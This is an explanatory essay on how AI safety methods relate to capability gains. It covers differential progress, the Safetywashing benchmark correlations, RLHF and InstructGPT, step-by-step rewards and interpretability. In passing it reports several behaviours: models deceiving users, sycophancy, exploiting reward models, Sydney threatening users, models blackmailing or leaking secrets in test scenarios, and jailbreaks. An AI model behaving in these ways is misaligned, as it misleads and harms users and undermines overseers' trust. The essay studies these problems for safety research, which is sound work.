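| Model | Safety score | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
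| A, the starting point | 60 | 70 |
| B, improved by one method | 70 | 70 |
| C, improved by another method | 70 | 80 |

Both methods raise the safety score by 10 points, but the second also makes the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the second method's overall effect on safety unclear, because greater capability can improve or reduce safety. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable but may also get better at deceiving people.

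Differential progress means improving safety by more than capability gains would have improved it anyway. We can write the extra gain as

extra safety = ΔS − b × ΔK

where ΔS is the rise in the safety score, ΔK is the rise in the capability score, and *b* is the number of safety points that have usually come with each point of capability. If *b* is 1, model B has gained 10 extra points and model C none. Hendrycks and Mazeika also talk of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they add "so to speak", and it would be a mistake to calculate one. Model C's ratio is slightly higher than model A's (0.875 against 0.857), although C is just where ordinary progress would have led.

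Their stricter standard is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Their main example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote fifteen questions, which they call an x-risk sheet, to help researchers apply these ideas. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, then describe a way it could speed up capabilities. They also tick boxes for questions such as whether the work advances a task that capabilities researchers already study, and whether people who are good at the task tend to be more intelligent or better educated.

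One completed sheet is about *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels showing which actions are immoral. The project looks like pure safety research, but it also helped capabilities research. The team made a widely used software library generate text more efficiently so that their experiments would finish in a reasonable time. This is disclosed on the sheet, but the box for general capabilities is left unticked on the grounds that other tools already gave similar speedups. That seems a fair judgement, but Hendrycks and Mazeika both worked on the project. A researcher with more to lose could use the same reasoning to excuse a larger side effect.

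Hendrycks applied this to choosing projects as part of a wider approach he called pragmatic AI safety. He advised researchers to work on problems they can study with existing models, measure the effect on both safety and capabilities, and leave general capabilities to the many people already improving them. The list of suitable topics can change with the evidence. For instance, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using AI to help political leaders make better decisions, but say the idea would be less promising if it proved hard to pursue without raising general capabilities.

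*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds a similar test into a model of funding. An agency arranges for AI companies to share resources, charges them a fee, and spends the money on alignment research. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the funded work correlates with general capability. If ρ is 0.2, the model treats 80 percent of the money as improving safety and 20 percent as speeding up the race. Kapelko shows that the scheme works only if ρ stays low enough, and that arranging more deals can't make up for a bad choice of projects.

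However, a safety topic's correlation with capabilities doesn't show how much of its funding ends up advancing them. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to be better at anomaly detection, but a team can improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy. A funder that judged topics only by their correlation with capabilities might reject such a project. It would do better to measure how each method affects safety and capabilities.

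### Truthfulness

Truthfulness sounds like a safety goal, but Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that it combines three things:

- Accuracy is getting the facts right.
- Calibration is having the right amount of confidence.
- Honesty is saying what one believes.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one reports 95 percent confidence in every answer and the other reports 60 percent. They are equally accurate, but the second is much better calibrated. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is dishonest if it believes the answer is Canberra and says "Sydney" to please a user, but honest and inaccurate if it has mistakenly learned that the capital is Sydney.

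Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. This is good advice because it divides a vague aim into parts that researchers can measure separately. A developer could improve an overconfident model's calibration by lowering its stated confidence, without changing any of its answers.

Even these parts have some effect on what people can do with AI. An agent that detects its own uncertainty can stop and check, so it will make fewer mistakes. Ngo thinks that methods for extracting what a model has learned could also help people use the knowledge about protein folding buried in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists could then do more with AlphaFold even though it had learned nothing new.

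### Robustness, reward models and tests for dangerous skills

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. According to the completed risk sheet for a well-known paper on the method, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training much more expensive. By the standard of differential progress, that makes it a very clear case of safety research. But the distinction between aiming and ability misclassifies it as capabilities research, because recognising an altered image is an ability. According to the same sheet, other researchers used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models, so whether the method counts only as safety research can depend on the kind of system.

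A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Improving the reward model should help them give the chatbot the goals they intend. But people prefer answers from smarter models, so a reward model that captures their preferences across many tasks will also reward the chatbot for being more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about summaries or computer code, which would probably reduce this side effect. Making the reward model harder to fool might make the chatbot both safer and more capable, because developers could train it for longer before it starts exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

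A test for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, is different because it doesn't change the model. *Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026) classes such testing as indirect work, not alignment. A thorough test has to find the most a model can do, so testers may discover better ways of prompting it, which other people could use for ordinary tasks. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, which recommends such tests, discusses how working on them could cause unintended harm.

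The criteria therefore classify the examples differently. The table leaves out intention because a researcher could do any of this work hoping to make AI safer.

| Work | Does it improve aim? | Does it target worst cases? | Does it improve safety without raising general capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | Not usually | No |
| Calibration | No | Sometimes | Largely |
| Honesty | Yes | Sometimes | Largely |
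| Adversarial training of image classifiers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A reward model based on users' preferences | Yes | Not usually | No |
| A test for dangerous skills | No | Yes | Measuring the model before and after can't show this |

Differential progress sorts them best. It separates honesty from accuracy and adversarial training from the ordinary reward model, and critics can check the result. It also partly addresses Ngo's complaint about rationalisation, since a measured rise in capability is harder to explain away than a forecast. But researchers could still choose capability tests that their method happens not to affect, so someone else should choose the tests.

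Its main weakness is that it measures a method's effect on a particular model, while much research produces knowledge that people later apply to other models. It also can't predict what people will do with the results. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that even with a technical advance in safety, it matters who receives the idea and how they use it. For example, a test showing that a model can help design a weapon might lead a careful developer to delay the model's release, but it might also lead a hostile government to try to steal the model.

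## Testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything but capability

To show that a method improves safety by more than capability gains alone would, researchers need a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) that doesn't just measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) made the first systematic attempt to find out which safety benchmarks meet this condition. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety, as a company would if it trained a larger model and then advertised its higher truthfulness score. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had already urged researchers to measure effects on both safety and capabilities, co-wrote the paper.

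The study covered open language models available by mid-2024. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest of them, such as Llama-3 70B, so the figures apply to an earlier generation.

### How the study measured capability

Ren and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
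2. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They looked for the weighted total of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and the study uses it as a model's capabilities score.
4. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
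5. They compared the order of the models by capabilities score with their order on each safety benchmark.

If there were only two tests, and their scores tended to rise together, each test would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.41. In the study, the chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

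The study analysed 26 chat models separately from 27 base models, which have only been pretrained. The capabilities score, a single number for each model, accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in results on the 12 tests among the chat models and 78.3 percent among the base models.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose five models have these ranks:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
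|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues would write 0.8 as 80 percent, but this doesn't mean capability explains 80 percent of safety. The correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the models are, so it would be 0.8 whether the safety scores ran from 10 to 90 or from 50 to 51.

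A correlation below 40 percent counted as low. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Among chat models, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

### What the study found

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The table gives the main results for chat models.

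| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench (a language model grades conversations) | 78.7% |
| Preference alignment | Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text adventure games) | −49.9% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
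| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Supervising advanced AI | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 77.7% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% (with accuracy) |
| Calibration | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Robustness | ANLI (questions chosen to fool earlier models) | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
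| Sycophancy | Avoiding the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP (biology, chemistry and hacking) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The two calibration results differ so much because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers, the score is

(share correct − confidence)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

A lower Brier score is better, and only the first of its two terms measures calibration. A model that gets 60 percent of answers right and reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that gets 90 percent right and always reports 100 percent confidence is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Anyone comparing different models by their Brier scores would mostly be comparing their accuracy.

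### Negative correlations

A negative correlation means that the more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. This is almost inevitable for hazardous knowledge, since the benchmark asks about dangerous subjects and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer questions correctly. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily use such a benchmark for safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. But a correlation of −87.5 percent ties the benchmark to capability as closely as 87.5 percent would. A developer could get an excellent score by training a model that knew little biology of any kind, so someone would still have to check what else the model had lost.

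The result for sycophancy is more surprising. More capable models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want, perhaps because they were better at working out what it was. Training on human feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy was almost the same in base models, at −65.6 percent.

Jailbreaks are prompts meant to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was −79.2 percent in base models but −31.4 percent in chat models. Base models have not been trained to refuse requests, so a more capable one is presumably better at giving the harmful answer. If that is right, the further training that chat models receive removed much of the link between capability and giving harmful answers.

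Ren and colleagues emphasise that these results would have been hard to guess. The jailbreak results fit the argument that all robustness tests are separate from capability because they concern rare failures and not average performance. The results on ANLI don't fit it, and neither do those on a set of confusing photographs, where image classifiers' scores had a 97.9 percent correlation with their ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues conclude that "alignment theory", by which they mean abstract arguments about which research to prioritise, is a counterproductive guide to machine learning research. This goes further than their evidence, which shows that such arguments predict correlations badly but not that they are bad at identifying which dangers matter.

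### From correlations to research projects

The study compares different models, so its correlations don't show what happens when a safety method changes one model. The overconfident model from the earlier example got 60 percent of answers right. Lowering its confidence from 95 to 60 percent would improve its Brier score from 0.3625 to 0.24 without changing any of its answers. So even when a benchmark is 95.5 percent correlated with accuracy, a team can make real progress on it without any capabilities externality.

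Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare techniques on a single model, but they worry that people won't keep to this use. Early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. That is a good reason not to make the Brier score a public target, but it doesn't show that calibration research makes models more capable.

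Past correlations may also reflect how companies happened to develop their models. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by the study's authors, one reader pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for hazardous knowledge could become positive. The reader added that someone could make a benchmark look independent of capability by including more models with extra safety training. One of the authors agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

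The post's main advice is to work on safety problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. This is sensible for a researcher deciding where extra effort will add most, but a property can improve with capability and still be inadequate. If five increasingly capable models resisted 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 percent of attacks, the correlation would be perfect and the best model would still fail 86 percent of the time. In the discussion of the post, a co-author acknowledged that when scores vary so little, targeted safety work may produce much larger gains than extra capability would.

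A negative correlation with capability now does not guarantee that a problem will persist. The post notes that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and says it would be reasonable to expect the same pattern for sycophancy.

### Why a low correlation isn't enough

A benchmark that assigned scores at random would be useless, but it would usually have a low correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good. Still, researchers who follow their advice to design "decorrelated" benchmarks risk choosing a worse measure because its correlation is lower.

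Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provide an example. They studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and says whether each one is safe. There are several ways to score the answers:

| Scoring method | Correlation with MMLU | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Score for always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0 |
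| Specificity, the share of safe records judged safe | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy, the average success rate on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specificity correlates least with capability, but a model that never answers "unsafe" gets a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy doesn't reward giving the same answer every time, although it correlates much more strongly with capability. Telling safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour takes some skill, so a good test of it will probably favour capable models. On the official score, a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested.

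### Results from newer models

Later studies also find that some safety scores follow capability and others don't. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, the later name for Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a test of alignment. Both uses are understandable because people prefer answers from capable models, but a study's result can depend on whether it counts such a test as a measure of safety or of capability.

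The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues found that the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among their first nine models and 0.16 among 20. They also tested how well models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models did worse among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40, though with such small samples the difference could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their more moderate figures may be similarly unstable.

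A further difficulty is that an AI agent may do no harm in a test only because it isn't competent enough. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined eight agents that operate phones and found that general capability correlated at 0.906 with one safety score and 0.239 with another.

In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, so they weren't limited to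 the generation that Ren and colleagues had tested.

Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other tests of bias.

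They also found that a benchmark's format was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it resembled. Some of the link between safety and capability scores may therefore come from using the same kind of question. They warn that weak correlations among safety benchmarks needn't mean the benchmarks are bad. Bias in approving loans and bias in telling stories, for example, could be separate problems.

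The most encouraging result for the separability claim is that safety varied widely among models of similar ability. Among the more capable models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. Capability clearly didn't determine how these models behaved. But the scores don't show what the developers of the safer models did differently, or whether it also made those models more capable.

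## Safety methods that made models more capable, and some that did not

To find out what a safety method does, we have to look at its effects on both the model and the wider field. Researchers can measure the effect on the model by comparing one trained with the method and one trained without it. They usually have to infer the effect on the field from what people did with the method afterwards, because nobody can rerun history without it.

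### How training on human feedback began

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A video game supplies the reward as a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that correctly rewards a robot for scrambling an egg. With a rough formula, the robot may score well without doing what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from people's choices instead. The method had both a safety motive and a capabilities motive from the start. They hoped it would help with the danger of AI systems having the wrong objectives, on which they cited Bostrom. They also wrote that handling vague goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with large neural networks).

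In their version, three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a game or simulation and adjusts itself to get more of the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The reward model allows for some unpredictability in those choices. If it predicts a total reward of R for the first clip and S for the second, then

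P(the person prefers the first clip) = e<sup>R</sup> / (e<sup>R</sup> + e<sup>S</sup>)

If R is 2 and S is 1, the probability that the person picks the first clip is about 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers it to 71 percent. If the person picks the second clip, training raises S relative to R.

Agents learned most of the standard tasks in the experiments from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, without ever seeing the real score. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to reward with a formula. On some tasks, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real score, perhaps because people gave them more useful hints along the way. The effect on capability is therefore well documented, and it was one of the aims.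 The method let people teach skills they could recognise but not demonstrate or define.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. In one example, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained a series of models called InstructGPT in three steps:

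1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model. This step used about 31,000 prompts.

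The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

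The improvement also took little computing compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That figure leaves out the contractors' work and earlier experiments. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A company that cared only about its customers would have had good reason to adopt the method.

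Whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 depends on the test. At first, it did worse at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning performance lost by training a model to do what people want. They reduced the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other three tests.

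GPT-3 already had much of InstructGPT's apparent skill. It could answer questions about computer code, for example, but it needed more careful prompting, and it answered one of the published examples correctly only about half the time. InstructGPT's training seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use. The gain was modest for specialists who knew how to write good prompts and large for everyone else. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count it as a gain in general capabilities.

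The safety benefits were uneven as well. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without such a request. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Greater obedience accounted for much of the gain in both usefulness and safety, so it is hard to see how they could have achieved one without the other.

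### How much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and wrote that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with small differences in data collection (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI has documented that a method developed partly for safety went into the product that brought language models to the general public, but not how much the method contributed to the product's success.

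In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defends his work between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it would be impractical to train AI using expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people would move on to harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't easily check. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at that point, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

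In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that at least half of that effect was due to human feedback. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT took off mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, when few people realised how good language models had become.

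Three comparisons help show whether imitation would have done nearly as well. In the most direct one, from the InstructGPT paper, people preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a model that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a clear advantage, though it doesn't measure how much better InstructGPT's answers were.

Christiano compared two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning. He had seen only modest differences between them on similar tasks. But other participants noted that OpenAI might have changed other things, including the pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

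The critic's example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without reinforcement learning from human feedback. If so, the critic argued, the method determined whether a company could sell the product. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained by imitation did not. This comparison is the weakest, since it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney. Still, a company may care less about the quality of a chatbot's typical answer than about how often the chatbot embarrasses the company, which average ratings can miss.

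### What would have happened without the safety researchers

Christiano was sure that someone would eventually have developed the method. He thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety, and the only other company that had set up the method by then was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

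Earlier research supports Christiano on this point. The 2017 paper cites a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, some from 2011, and its algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Its main contribution was making this approach work with large neural networks. By 2021, other teams were also training language models to follow instructions, using collections of standard language tasks.

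Ouyang and colleagues tested that alternative by training GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, but people preferred InstructGPT to them nearly four times out of five. So without the safety researchers, companies would probably still have had models that followed instructions, though the models might have been noticeably worse for a while. This is only an inference, and it gets weaker the further ahead we look, because other teams would have kept improving their methods.

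If the method was going to appear anyway, the safety researchers mainly affected when it appeared. One commenter argued that Christiano's work would then have made no difference overall. The reply was that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. Early work on human feedback gave safety researchers more time to build on it and companies more time to profit from it. Christiano found one argument against his own work especially persuasive. He had expected the next techniques, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, to become interesting with much smaller models, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had expected by waiting for others to develop human feedback.

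Christiano and the critic also estimated the delay. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later, while the critic thought the delay would have been closer to 8 to 16 weeks. If human feedback accounted for half of the critic's figure, its share would be 4 to 8 weeks. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and they differ mostly because the two disagree about how much an early burst of excitement changes an industry's later course.

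### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A language model often solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning. Researchers can train a reward model to judge the solution by its final answer (outcome supervision) or to judge every step (process supervision). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argued that process supervision is safer, because a model rewarded only for correct answers can learn to reach them by bad reasoning, or even to exploit mistakes in the scoring. Rewarding good steps instead teaches the model to reason in a way that people have approved and can follow.

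Lightman's team at OpenAI tested both methods as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback wrote many solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems.
2. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because correcting those taught it the most.
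3. The reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps.
4. For each new problem, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and the team checked the answer in the one with the highest score.

A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities, so one doubtful step can lower it sharply. A solution whose steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 scores about 0.45, while one with three steps at 0.85 scores about 0.61.

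The full set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. With this reward model, the system solved 78.2 percent of 500 problems that the team had kept out of the training data. GPT-4 might already have seen some of those problems, so the team also used recent exams, with 100 solutions per question. The table compares the two kinds of reward model with a majority vote, which picks the most common answer among the solutions.

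| Exam | Questions | Judging final answers | Judging steps | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, the reward model trained on final answers did worse than the vote. The comparison between the two reward models is not perfectly fair, because they learned from different solutions. The team therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. The models trained to judge steps still did clearly better. An earlier team had found no difference in final results on school arithmetic problems, but Lightman and colleagues think this was because that team collected far fewer labels.

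Lightman and colleagues described their result as a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer also performed better, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. But they measured only whether the answers were correct, which is evidence of capability. They argued that judging steps was safer but did not test whether it made a model more honest or less likely to exploit its reward.

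The reward model also improved only the choice between solutions. The team deliberately postponed using it to train the model that wrote them. Picking the best of 1,860 solutions can still be a large practical improvement, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes the method among its examples. The paper gives the gain over judging final answers as about 8 percent.

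### What became of step-by-step rewards

Other researchers quickly took up the idea, citing Lightman's team. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four later methods that replaced the human labellers with a calculation. Roughly, a program takes a solution up to a certain step and has a model finish it many times. If most attempts reach the right answer, the step is probably good. This is far cheaper than paying people, but it weakens the original argument for safety, because a step now counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it.

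Others have had language models check the steps. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a model judges whether each step follows from the problem and the valid steps before it. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman's result in support of a program that checks the arithmetic and the sources in answers to financial questions. Both papers use the idea to get more correct or more reliable answers, as one would expect of a safety method that also improves performance.

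It is much less clear that step-by-step rewards helped to produce the reasoning models that companies began selling in 2024, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI had the data and the people, so the method plausibly influenced its own reasoning models somewhat, but this is an inference. The R1 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a well-documented counterexample. DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding steps but gave up, partly because the model could learn to exploit the reward model. They relied mainly on rewarding correct final answers, the method that Lightman's team had considered less safe.

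### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Ngo worried that this knowledge could help people build better models as well as inspect them, and in at least one case it seems to have done so. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

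Later that year, a team developing H3, an alternative to the Transformer meant to process long texts with less computation, built a small artificial task around this behaviour. Earlier designs of the same type did badly on it, and the team designed H3 to do well. The team's paper documents this link. But the team also used an older task that tests whether a model can look up something it read earlier, and the earlier designs showed much the same weakness there. The team might therefore have reached a similar design without the research on induction heads.

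Other uses of interpretability have changed a model's behaviour more than its skill. When Wang and colleagues weakened the "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models, the models behaved better, but nobody expected them to improve at mathematics. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and is turning to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These monitors don't change the model's abilities, but the same tools could show developers why a model makes mistakes, so their effect on capabilities will depend partly on who uses them and for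 what.

### Methods that reduced capability

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers can easily show this by training the same network with and without it. A common explanation is that ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that help identify objects but that an attacker can change without anyone noticing. A network that learns to ignore these patterns is safer but loses some useful information.

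Removing harmful text from a model's training data can also make the model less capable. Ouyang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a language model trained on filtered text produced less harmful writing but was slightly worse at predicting text overall. They also cite evidence that attempts to make models less toxic can make them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because such text is more likely to contain words that a crude filter treats as offensive.

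In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can now download. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company reduced one dangerous skill, the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in, and gave both versions its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

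| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

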